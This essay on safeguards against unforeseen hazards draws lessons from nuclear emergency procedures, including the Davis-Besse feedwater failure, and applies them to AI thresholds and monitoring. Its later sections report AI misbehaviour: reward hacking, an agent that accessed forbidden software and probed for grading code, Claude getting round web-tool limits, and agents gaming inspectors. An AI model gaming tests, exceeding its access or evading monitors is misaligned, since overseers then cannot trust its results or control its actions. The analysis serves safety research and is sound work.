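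Operators check each function with a *status tree*, a short series of yes-or-no questions about instrument readings. Each tree leads to a colour. Green means the function is satisfied, yellow that it is not, orange that it faces a severe challenge, and red that it is in immediate danger. If a function is red, operators stop whatever else they are doing and restore it. If two are red, they start with the one higher on the list.

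Farley's operators still try to identify the accident first, and if they recognise it, they follow a recovery procedure written for it. They monitor the status trees at the same time. The function-based procedures are a last resort for combinations of failures that the other procedures do not cover.

### Restoring a lost heat sink

After a shutdown at a plant like Farley, water carries the fuel's remaining heat from the core to the steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water. Pumps must replace this *feedwater* as it turns to steam. If the pumps stop, the steam generators boil dry and can no longer remove heat from the core.

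Farley's operators need only two readings to recognise the danger. They first check whether at least one steam generator has a water level above 6% on its gauge. If none does, they check whether feedwater is flowing at more than 377 gallons a minute, enough to restore the level. If it isn't, the condition is red, whether a pump broke, a fire burned through its cables or somebody closed the wrong valve.

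In a draft procedure that Westinghouse (1982) sent to the NRC, operators then try one source of water after another:

1. They open the valves and start the pumps of the auxiliary feedwater system, the plant's emergency supply. If its tank is low, they switch to another source.
2. If that fails, they try to restore the main feedwater supply.
3. If that fails too, they quickly lower the pressure in a steam generator so that pumps from another part of the plant, the condensate system, can push water into it.
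4. If the reactor's temperature and pressure are still rising, they turn to "bleed and feed". They pump water directly into the reactor's cooling system and open relief valves to let the hot water and steam out.

If the reactor starts to heat up during the earlier steps, the operators skip to bleed and feed. They must make sure water can get in before they open the relief valves, because otherwise they would drain the reactor. Meanwhile, they keep trying to get a steam generator working again.

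### A total loss of feedwater in 1985

Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a different design but a similar procedure, faced this emergency on June 9, 1985. The NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) describes how one main feedwater pump stopped at 1:35 a.m. and the reactor shut down 30 seconds later. Two valves then closed when they should have stayed open, cutting off the steam that drove the other main pump.

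An operator tried to start the emergency supply but pressed the wrong two buttons, which cut both steam generators off from it. The shift supervisor corrected the mistake about a minute later. By then both emergency pumps had run too fast and shut down, and the valves between them and the steam generators would not reopen.

Staff ran to locked rooms deep in the plant, where they opened the valves by hand and struggled to restart the pumps. The assistant shift supervisor prepared a small electric pump that the plant had taken out of service. He took about four minutes to do this, while operators had needed 15 to 20 in practice. Water reached the steam generators after they had essentially boiled dry, and the plant suffered no major damage. The NRC estimated that without the crew's recovery, the core could have been uncovered in 37 minutes.

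The crew restored cooling without knowing why so much equipment had failed. When the NRC published its report the next month, investigators had not yet found the root causes of most of the faults. This is strong evidence that people can control an accident before anyone can explain it, although the crew had to find out which pumps and valves were not working.

The night also exposed a weakness in the last step. The procedure required bleed and feed once both steam generators were dry, but the control room gauges could not show this reliably, and the display system that should have helped was out of order. The shift supervisor knew that bleed and feed would release radioactive water inside the containment building and close the plant for days of cleaning. He held off, and the pumps came back in time. When using a safeguard has consequences like these, people may wait too long to use it.

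*An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) tested how far crews could rely on such procedures, using 38 runs in training simulators at two plants. In some runs, crews lost the heat sink while a relief valve was leaking, and the procedures did not help them find the leak. Most crews found it, even though their efforts to restore the heat sink were cooling the reactor and masking the symptoms. In each scenario, however, at least one crew, or about 10%, had difficulty identifying the problem and responding properly.

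Different accidents can also produce similar symptoms, and *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* warns that this could lead operators to respond ineffectively. Function-based procedures therefore reduce the need for diagnosis without removing it.

### How many layers are enough

*Defence in depth* means using several independent layers of protection, so that one overlooked failure does not lead to disaster. In 1967, a US nuclear official described three lines of defence for a reactor: good design and construction to prevent accidents, safety systems to stop a mishap from growing, and further systems to limit the escape of radioactive material.

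Experts disagree about how to decide when a plant has enough layers. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, addressed this dispute in a letter to the NRC's chairman, *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999). The letter includes a paper by Sorensen, Apostolakis, Kress and Powers that distinguishes a "structuralist" view from a "rationalist" one.

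Structuralists ask what would happen if each barrier failed, and require another safeguard behind it. They want every plant to have a containment building and an emergency plan, however small analysts think the chance of needing them is. Rationalists set numerical safety targets, use PRA to check whether a plant meets them, and add protection to compensate for whatever is uncertain or missing in the analysis. Both groups accept that analysis is imperfect, but only rationalists base the amount of protection on how imperfect it is.

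ACRS notes that if a plant's core damage frequency is 1 in 10,000 per year, a containment building that fails half the time is generally enough to meet the NRC's goal for a neighbour's risk of prompt death. A rationalist would demand a better building only if the estimate was too uncertain. On this view, a plant might conceivably need no containment building at all.

The rationalists have good reasons for wanting calculation. ACRS complained that officials had used "arbitrary appeals to defense in depth" to delay sensible changes. The layers also had gaps that engineers found only through PRA. In one, the reactor's high-pressure cooling system leaks into connected low-pressure pipes, which can carry radioactive water out of the containment building without breaching it.

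But a rationalist who wants to compensate for an incomplete analysis has to know roughly how incomplete it is. ACRS suggested limiting the uncertainty that a PRA can calculate, and setting the limit low enough to allow for the uncertainty the PRA misses. Choosing that limit is a matter of judgement, and the four experts accept that neither view offers a reliable way to tell when protection is sufficient.

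They propose keeping the structuralist view for the main lines of defence and using the rationalist view for the details below them, although they expect rationalism to provide the stronger foundation as PRA improves. This compromise is persuasive for unlisted hazards. At Three Mile Island, the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material, and it didn't depend on anyone having foreseen how the accident would unfold. At the lower levels, someone usually has to notice a gap before anyone can compensate for it. ACRS gives the example of smoke, which fire analyses of the time left out. It suggested requiring barriers to stop smoke from spreading, which it could do only because experts knew about the omission.

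### When one cause defeats several layers

Extra layers help much less against a common-cause failure, which can defeat all of them at once. Suppose each layer fails about 1 time in 100. Let *c* be the chance of a shared cause that disables every layer, and *q* the chance that a layer fails for its own separate reasons. The chance that all *n* layers fail is:

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*ⁿ

If a tenth of each layer's failures come from the shared cause, *c* is 0.1% and *q* is about 0.9%:

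| Number of layers | Chance that all fail, with no shared cause | Chance that all fail, with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

When safety layers can fail from a shared cause, adding a third layer of the same kind gives almost no extra protection. Adding one that the shared cause cannot affect, even if it fails 1 time in 100, would reduce the chance that every layer fails from 1 in 925 to 1 in 92,500. For an unlisted hazard, nobody knows *c*, because the analysts may have overlooked the shared cause itself.

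Both emergency pumps at Davis-Besse ran on steam, and both shut down in the same way. The small electric pump needed no steam, so the fault that stopped the others could not stop it. But an extra layer can create a new common cause of failure. The plant had isolated the electric pump because its pipework ran through the rooms that held the emergency pumps, and a burst pipe might have damaged them.

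### Portable equipment and "Disease X"

The 2011 tsunami at Fukushima flooded the plant and disabled several layers of protection at once. In March 2012, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American plants to prepare for an extreme external event that cuts off all alternating-current power and normal access to cooling water. The order is based on the lost functions, so a plant has to be ready for them whether the cause is a flood, a storm or something else. Under the industry's programme, called FLEX, plants keep portable pumps, generators, hoses and cables on site, and depots in Memphis and Phoenix can send more.

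Temporary equipment had already worked at the nearby Fukushima Daini plant. The tsunami damaged the plant's cooling systems too, but one connection to the grid survived. About 200 workers laid nine kilometres of temporary cable in roughly a day and restored cooling before any fuel melted. At Fukushima Daiichi, where the damage was worse, workers improvised with fire engines and car batteries but could not keep three reactor cores from melting. Having equipment ready should help workers restore cooling sooner, though drills cannot show how it would perform in a real disaster.

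FLEX still depends partly on the hazard list. Plants must store the equipment where it will survive, so engineers design the storage for the earthquakes, floods and winds they expect at that site. An unlisted event could destroy both the installed pumps and their replacements.

The World Health Organization used a similar idea in 2018, when it added "Disease X" to its list of priority diseases. The name stands for a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to cause human disease. The WHO wanted to encourage preparations that would help against many pathogens, such as vaccine methods that scientists can adapt quickly.

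COVID-19 soon provided a test. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, the first volunteer in a vaccine trial received an injection on March 16, and regulators authorised vaccines that December. The WHO's placeholder probably contributed only a little to this extraordinary speed, since much of the research began before 2018. The virus was also an easier test than a wholly unfamiliar pathogen, because it was a close relative of two on the WHO's list, SARS and MERS. A method that works on many viruses can still fail on the next one, and researchers still have no vaccine for HIV after knowing about it for more than 40 years.

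Researchers developed COVID-19 vaccines quickly, but many people died before the vaccines were widely available. The WHO estimates that the pandemic caused nearly 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. General measures such as isolating patients can work sooner than a new vaccine, but only if people can tell who is infectious.

### Counterparts in AI

AI developers already use some safeguards that do not depend on naming a hazard. In a *staged release*, a developer gives a model to a small group before making it widely available. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists this as a possible safety measure. Staged release limits any harm that grows with the number of users and gives the developer time to react. But the developer can react only if someone is measuring something the harm affects. Before OpenAI released the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, it tried the new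 version on a small group, who seemed to like it. Staged release also gives little protection against a harm that takes years to appear, or one that a single early user could cause.

Limits on access can work even if nobody knows what a model or an intruder is trying to do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. To use hypothetical figures, copying one terabyte of weights would take about 28 hours at ten megabytes a second, but 17 minutes at a gigabyte a second. The limit gives security staff time to notice a theft, whether the thief is a spy, an employee or the model itself. It does not prevent harm done through ordinary conversations with the model.

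Isolating a model from the internet has the same gap, and its layers may not be independent. In Anthropic's tests, the configuration error that let Claude reach real organisations' systems also made its instructions false, because they described a simulation without internet access. Claude therefore had less reason to be careful when its actions could affect real systems. Switching off live internet access, as Anthropic later did, does not depend on the model understanding its situation.

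Incident response is another safeguard that can start from consequences. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) includes a developer's capacity to respond to emergencies in the evidence that regulators could require. Under the EU's code, developers whose model was involved must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five and a death within ten. These categories cover incidents with causes that nobody anticipated, but the deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of the incident. In the case of Claude's false police tip, that took more than two months. Reporting can prevent a repetition, but it comes too late to prevent an irreversible first harm.

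Developers can also halt a system, which covers the widest range of hazards because almost any harm that depends on a running model stops when the model does. OpenAI halted the flattering update, and it halted one kind of training after the Hugging Face incident. But a developer cannot halt copies of a model whose weights are already public, or take back dangerous advice that a user has saved. Like monitoring, halting may also fail if a model hides its behaviour, because staff then have no reason to stop it.

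Somebody must also be willing and able to give the order. In the documents that Carlucci and colleagues reviewed, nobody had the power to narrow a model's internal use. Staff may also delay a shutdown under competitive pressure, as in Mylius's scenario. The supervisor at Davis-Besse similarly put off an expensive procedure. Developers could make such delays harder to justify by writing down their own red conditions. For example, staff might have to halt an agent whenever its activity logs were incomplete or they could not account for its network connections, even without evidence that it was doing anything dangerous.

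No short list of functions could cover AI as well as Farley's six cover a reactor, because AI harms do not all have to pass through the same barriers. A developer could still name a few functions that matter for many hazards, such as knowing where every copy of the weights is, keeping complete records of what its agents do, and being able to stop them. Maintaining these functions would help if an agent behaved in a way nobody foresaw, but would help much less if the harm came from millions of people using the model as the developer intended.

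## Autonomy and AI research ability as stand-ins for unlisted hazards

Safeguards such as isolation and constant monitoring are expensive, so a developer has to decide when a model is capable enough to need them. For a listed hazard, it can test the model for the dangerous ability. Nobody can write such a test for an unlisted hazard, but evaluators can measure a *generic capability category*, an ability that could contribute to many different harms. The main examples are autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out long tasks without human help, and the ability to do AI research.

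### From a general ability to an unnamed harm

The argument for using these categories has four steps:

1. Many severe harms, including some that nobody has named, are possible only if an AI system has certain general abilities.
2. Evaluators can measure those abilities without knowing what the harms are.
3. A developer can therefore set a threshold below the level of ability that the harms require.
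4. When a model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, which also protect people from the unnamed harms.

Licensing authorities reason in much the same way when they limit new riders to less powerful motorcycles. They can't predict each crash, but they know many serious crashes involve speed.

Autonomy matters because many harms depend on it. A model that loses track of its plan after ten minutes cannot run a month-long fraud by itself, whatever form the fraud takes. AI research ability matters mainly because a model that speeds up research could help produce successors with unfamiliar abilities, and people would have less time to work out what those successors might do. OpenAI worries that its oversight would then be too weak to "identify and mitigate new risks". Anthropic argues that AI research alone could speed up progress until all the threats in its policy "(and more)"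 develop very quickly. The phrase "and more" extends the threshold to hazards the policy does not list.

### The current thresholds

Anthropic's threshold for automated research, in the version that took effect on July 8, 2026, covers fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now the company tests only AI research, which probably suits current models best and is easier to assess. Its models would cross the threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerated dramatically, probably because of automated research.

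OpenAI set its thresholds in April 2025. In August 2026, it announced that it needed a broader approach than its current framework, but it still used the framework's categories when it released Astra in September.

| Category | Status | What a model must be able to do | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI self-improvement, High | Tracked | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career engineering assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
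| AI self-improvement, Critical | Tracked | Outperform human research scientists, or cut the time between model generations to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for several months | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Long-range autonomy | Under study | Carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | A report on safeguards against misalignment, if the model is also High or Critical in a tracked category |
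| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Under study | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, gain resources and do severe harm through illegal acts, without using the tracked abilities | Make it a tracked category |

Under these rules, long-range autonomy requires extra safeguards only when a model is already dangerous in a way OpenAI has listed. Autonomous replication is closer to a stand-in for unlisted hazards, because its definition excludes harms that depend on the tracked abilities. But OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for it.

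Google DeepMind's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes thresholds for models that could speed up AI research to "potentially destabilizing levels". Before releasing a model that reaches one of these thresholds, Google reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is manageable. For the more advanced thresholds, it also reviews a safety case before using the model widely inside the company. In April 2026 Google added lower thresholds in some areas to detect less extreme risks sooner.

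### How autonomy lost its place

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication. In October 2024, Anthropic reduced this to a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and faster preparation but not automatically trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and no longer thought that abilities at the original level justified its next set of safeguards. In the same revision, it added a threshold for AI research, citing the danger of "rapid, unpredictable advances". Autonomy remains one condition in Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned systems, which also requires that people rely heavily on the system and give it access to sensitive assets.

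OpenAI made a similar change. "Model autonomy" was one of four tracked categories in its 2023 framework. In 2025, OpenAI split it into self-improvement, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication. It kept only self-improvement as a tracked category because it considered the threat models for the others too immature.

Google had tried thresholds for instrumental reasoning, meant to warn when a model starts to think deceptively. In September 2025, according to Flynn and colleagues, Google added rules on misalignment to its AI research thresholds. Models at that level might act without direction, and developers would probably use them to build other AI systems.

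These decisions are sensible, but they weaken the case for autonomy as a stand-in. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it can identify a plausible path from that ability to severe harm, among other criteria. Autonomous replication did not qualify because nobody had described the paths well enough, but a stand-in is most useful when nobody can describe those paths. AI research ability avoids this problem because part of its threat model is that new hazards may appear faster than people can identify them.

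### METR's time horizon

METR measures autonomy by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its researchers record or estimate how long each software task takes a human expert, then have the model attempt it. The *time horizon* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the model's horizon, its chance of success is roughly:

1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

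Here *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1 and the horizon is 40 hours, the model completes 80% of 10-hour tasks, 50% of 40-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do nearly everything in METR's test suite, which contained few very long tasks, and researchers had often guessed how long those tasks would take a person.

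The title of METR's November 20, 2026 update states that AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the latest models, including Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

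Equal steps on this scale do not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

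The horizon can overstate what a model can do in ordinary work, where success is harder to check. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's tasks and that none met its standard for an employee.

But a horizon can also understate the danger, because an attacker who tries repeatedly can succeed at a task well beyond the model's horizon. In the example above, the model completes only 20% of 160-hour tasks, but if an attacker makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. The actual chance may be lower, since attempts may fail for the same reason and early failures may alert the victim.

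### Measuring AI research ability

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes five tests of self-improvement. In one, the model must find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, work that had taken experienced researchers hours or days. Astra fixed 32 of the 41 (78%), which was below the score OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. In another test, the model must train a small language model as fast as possible on one processor. Astra did better than its predecessor, but OpenAI notes that this does not show it could design and carry out a training run for a frontier model. OpenAI had already retired one older test because models were reaching the top of its scale, and another because some of its problems were impossible to solve under test conditions.

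Anthropic also looks at how fast AI improves as a result of the research. Under its July 2026 policy, acceleration counts as dramatic if Anthropic observes or expects twice the normal rate of progress. The new rate must also be twice the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, caused much of the change.

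In Anthropic's worked example, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together give a 9-fold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the rate of progress has doubled if a single year brings that much.

In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified in its public log of policy changes that it does not mean doubling researchers' productivity. If more productive researchers doubled the pace of algorithmic progress while computing power still only tripled, the year's gain would be 3 × 3² = 27, equivalent to a year and a half of normal progress.

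In July, Anthropic added that its models would not cross the threshold by this route if AI only kept progress going at its old pace. For instance, a chip shortage might have cut the yearly gain from 9-fold to 3-fold had AI not made up the difference. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress from what it would otherwise have been, but progress would be no faster than before. This exclusion makes sense for a threshold meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. It makes the threshold less suitable as a stand-in for unlisted hazards, because models would still gain new abilities every year while people did less of the research and perhaps understood less of it.

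### Harms that need little autonomy

The first step of the argument fails for harms that do not require the measured ability. A person can become emotionally dependent on a chatbot through thousands of short conversations. The chatbot must be pleasant and always available, but it does not have to use tools, make long plans or do research. A model with a time horizon of a few minutes might be enough. ChatGPT's flattery of users after its April 2025 update didn't depend on autonomy either.

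OpenAI treats emotional dependence as part of ordinary model safety. It trains Astra not to encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age and tests how the model handles emotional reliance among teenagers. The hazard is therefore now listed in the widest sense, but an autonomy threshold would not have helped anyone discover it.

A small effect on many people can be severe, and it could come from a model that is no better at autonomous work than its predecessors. If a hypothetical product with 500 million users raised each user's yearly chance of death by 1 in 100,000, it would kill 5,000 people a year, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A defender of the autonomy and AI research thresholds could answer that they are meant for catastrophes, which usually require a powerful system, but this is probably true of sudden catastrophes rather than gradual ones.

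### When no single ability is essential

Even a harm that requires a powerful system may not require any particular ability. In their review of safety frameworks, Collman, Rogero and Brewer object that there need not be a minimal set of capabilities for a given harm. A developer who argues that a model is safe because it lacks some ability assumes that the harm cannot happen without that ability.

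A model trying to take ten million dollars from a company could combine hacking with long-range planning, or persuasion with knowledge of how the company approves payments. A threshold for long-range planning would give no warning of the second method. To cover both, a developer would have to track at least one ability from each combination, such as planning and persuasion. But nobody can list the combinations for a harm that hasn't been named, so nobody can check whether the thresholds cover them.

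Abilities can also substitute for one another to varying degrees. A model that plans badly might succeed by making many attempts, running many copies of itself or paying people to do the difficult parts. There may be no level of planning ability below which the harm is impossible, so a developer could set almost any threshold without being sure it came early enough.

This objection is convincing against treating a score below the threshold as proof of safety, but weaker against using the threshold as a warning. If most paths to unnamed harms involve autonomy, an autonomy threshold will usually provide some warning, although the proportion that do is unknown. A developer can cover more paths by tracking more abilities, but will also get more false alarms.

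### Thresholds that come too late or are too vague

In early 2026, Anthropic's policy had two threshold levels for AI research ability, and the lower one was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. On February 10, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements that were "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. When a threshold is vague, acting before a model has clearly crossed it is a good response.

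Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The current threshold is considerably higher than automating entry-level work, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has "proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic also suggests that it may be worth adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

A single clear number would not solve the problem if the measurement were imprecise. The top of the range for Opus 4.6's time horizon was more than 12 times the bottom, so a developer with a limit of, say, 24 hours could not have told whether the model exceeded it. Abilities also change quickly between assessments. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon more than triples in six months, the longest gap Anthropic allows between its regular risk reports. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, which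 should shorten the delay.

Forecasts can help a developer prepare, but they have tended to be too low. In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance that it would exceed 40. By November it had reached about 40 hours.

Astra triggered a warning for a named hazard before it triggered one for the generic category. OpenAI found that the model had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, while its score for fixing research bugs was still below the level that indicates High self-improvement capability. A developer relying only on the bug-fixing test would have had no reason to strengthen its safeguards.

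OpenAI has since adopted a simpler trigger for monitoring. In August 2026, it began to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations in which a model uses tools, for any model at least as capable as Astra's predecessor, Sol. Staff only need to know whether a model is roughly as capable as an older one and whether it has tools, so they can apply the rule without naming a harm or measuring research ability. The monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models being monitored. OpenAI introduced the requirement only after the Hugging Face incident, which prompted it.

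### Whether the safeguards fit

A threshold can work as intended and still trigger the wrong safeguard. When a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, the company requires stronger security controls but no new limits on what users can do. But Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that the threats behind its own AI research threshold generally did not depend on anyone stealing the model. It was more concerned about AI systems committing sabotage inside the company, which protection against theft would do little to prevent.

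Anthropic currently recommends much broader safeguards for a model that can automate research. Developers would protect the model from state-backed thieves, prevent even their own chief executive from misusing it, and show that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own. OpenAI and Anthropic started from similar abilities but chose different safeguards because they had different harms in mind. For an unlisted hazard, a developer has no particular harm to guide this choice. Halting development, OpenAI's response to Critical self-improvement, is the exception because it would prevent almost any harm that depends on building a more capable model.

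Anthropic's partial answer, mentioned earlier, is that safeguards built for a few severe threats can also help against others. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic also expects its work on sabotage to give it early experience with the kinds of problems it must solve to get ahead of some of its other priority threats.

How well a safeguard carries over to unlisted hazards depends on what it responds to. Limits on access to a model's weights work regardless of what a thief intends. OpenAI's misalignment monitoring is similarly broad, because OpenAI checks whether an agent is acting outside its user's instructions, for example by moving data without permission, and doesn't need to know why. It would be much less useful against a new kind of harm that the user had asked for.

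Filters for dangerous subjects carry over least to unlisted hazards. In OpenAI's system, a fast classifier first decides whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. A slower model then examines only those conversations for dangerous advice, so the system would probably miss a new hazard in materials science or finance. A company with such a system could adapt it to another subject much faster than it could build a new one, but someone would first have to name the subject.

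## AI systems that search for paths nobody listed

Filters for biology and cybersecurity don't cover any other subject. Such a gap matters more when something is searching for it. A pump breaks down for reasons unrelated to which of a plant's safeguards is weakest, but an AI system working towards a goal may try one route after another until it finds one that nobody blocked.

### One open path in a hundred

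Suppose that 100 paths lead to some harm and a developer has blocked 99 of them. A random failure follows a single path, so it has a 1% chance of following the open one. A system that can try *k* different paths finds the open one with probability:

*k* / 100

The chance is 50% with 50 tries and 99% with 99, which is why Collman and colleagues warn that covering 99% of the possible threats can mean defending successfully only 1% of the time.

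This calculation assumes that the system tries something different after each failure, that nobody stops it when an attempt fails, and that the open path serves its goal. Defenders have the most influence over whether a failed attempt ends the search. If staff notice each failed attempt with probability *d*, and halt the system when they do, the chance that it finds the open path within 50 tries is:

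(1 − (1 − *d*)⁵⁰) / (100 × *d*)

If staff notice one failed attempt in ten, the chance falls from 50% to about 10%. If they notice every one, it falls to 1%, the same as for the pump. A developer who doesn't know which path is open can therefore still remove most of the advantage an AI system gains by searching, as long as failed attempts are visible and somebody acts on them.

Sharing results makes a search more effective. If 100 agents each try one of 100 paths at random without communicating, the chance that at least one finds the open path is about 63%. If they can tell each other which paths are blocked, they are certain to find it.

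### Blocking one strategy at a time

In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the reference website Arbital, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described what may happen when developers block bad behaviour as they notice it. An imaginary AI system has the goal of making people happy. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving them heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, so it considers cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it starts planning to invent a new one. They forbid it to drug people at all, and it considers paying humans to do so. Each time, the system's best remaining plan is very similar to the last one but just outside the wording of the penalty.

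The pattern arises only when a system chooses actions for their consequences and has too many options for anyone to check. In noughts and crosses, a programmer who forbids the centre square can examine the other eight and be sure that none works almost as well, but nobody can do this for all the ways of influencing people. The pattern also requires that the developers cannot define exactly what they want. A chess program does not need an endless series of patches, because the rules define checkmate.

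In a comment on the article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that sensible developers would not build a system to maximise one thing subject to a list of exceptions, since such a design would fail for many other reasons. He was right that developers would look for other designs, and nobody writes a language model's goal as a formula. But developers still block bad behaviour piece by piece. OpenAI reports that it has patched the vast majority of the ways it has seen its models cheat on tasks, but that some still work. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool, which also fits the pattern.

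Arbital recommends letting a system take only approved kinds of action, rather than any action that isn't on a forbidden list. This is safer because an action nobody has thought of is forbidden by default. However, people may approve a tool without realising everything it can do.

### Predicting the win but not the moves

Yudkowsky makes a related point about chess in *Belief in Intelligence*. Someone who can't predict Garry Kasparov's next move can still be confident that he will beat a weaker player. A passenger in an unfamiliar city can predict that the friend driving will reach the airport, even if the passenger doesn't know any of the turns. Both predictions require knowing what the other person wants and trusting their ability to get it.

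A threat model is mostly a list of moves a system might make. Analysts should expect to predict many of them wrongly if the system searches better than they do. They may do better by predicting the results the system would aim for, but only if they know its goal.

### Exploiting the test

Developers rely on test results to judge whether a system is safe, and the system may find ways to influence those results too. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen. Three of them need no opponent: choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky errors, a measure that works in ordinary conditions may fail in extreme ones, and acting on a measure can break its link with the goal, as when a teacher raises marks without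 teaching anything.

In the adversarial form, an agent with different aims takes advantage of the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give a simple model:

*M*R = *G*R + *X*

*M*A = *G*A × *X*

Here *G*R is a regulator's goal, *M*R is the score the regulator uses to judge it, and *X* is anything else that affects the score. *G*A is the agent's goal, and the agent favours cases where *M*A is high.

Suppose an inspector approves runs of an AI system if the logs look orderly. Safe behaviour makes logs more orderly, but so does tidy record-keeping. An agent that wants extra access favours runs in which it gains access and keeps tidy records. If it scores runs by multiplying a score for access by a score for tidiness, runs in which it gains nothing and leaves a mess also score well, because two negative scores give a positive product. The inspector rejects those runs, so the approved ones are disproportionately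 those in which the agent got what it wanted. A hazard list can fail in the same way if developers treat passing its tests as proof of safety.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) examined what happens when developers push a model hard to score well on an imperfect measure of quality. The researchers did not expect their models to manipulate the measure, because the models were not powerful enough. They thought future models might be, and warned that their results might then no longer hold.

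Models now often score well in ways that a task's designers did not intend, which researchers call *reward hacking*. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. In an early example about ten years ago, an OpenAI system playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

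Training can also strengthen the habit of searching for such shortcuts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. During one training run, OpenAI found increasingly frequent attempts to look for hidden files or grading code and to probe the limits of the tools provided.

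### Estimating what an intelligent opponent will do

Risk analysts had already met this problem with human opponents. In 2008, a committee of the US National Research Council criticised the Department of Homeland Security's method for assessing bioterrorism risk, which used PRA and assigned fixed probabilities to terrorists' choices. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argued that PRA designed for engineered systems is generally unjustified for terrorism because terrorists look for information and compare attacks before choosing one.

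A terrorist may change plans because of what a government does with its risk estimate, whereas a pump's failure rate does not change because an engineer has estimated it. Suppose analysts expect an attack on a port with 80% probability and on a railway station with 20%. The government moves its guards to the port, the attackers see them, and the station becomes the better target. The estimate may have been reasonable, but it became wrong when the government acted on it.

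Defenders of PRA suggested that intelligence analysts could allow for what terrorists know. Brown and Cox replied that this may be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows things the analysts do not. For example, if one of ten depots has a broken alarm, analysts who don't know which one can only give each depot a 10% chance of attack, even if they are sure that the attackers know. The attackers will almost certainly choose the depot with the broken alarm.

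This objection is strong against giving each kind of attack a fixed probability. It is weaker against studying what attackers want or which losses would be worst, because neither requires predicting a particular choice. The objection also applies to AI systems that can investigate how people test them, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw and return a hidden code as proof. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards. The agents were meant to work separately and without internet access, but they shared an internal service for installing software.

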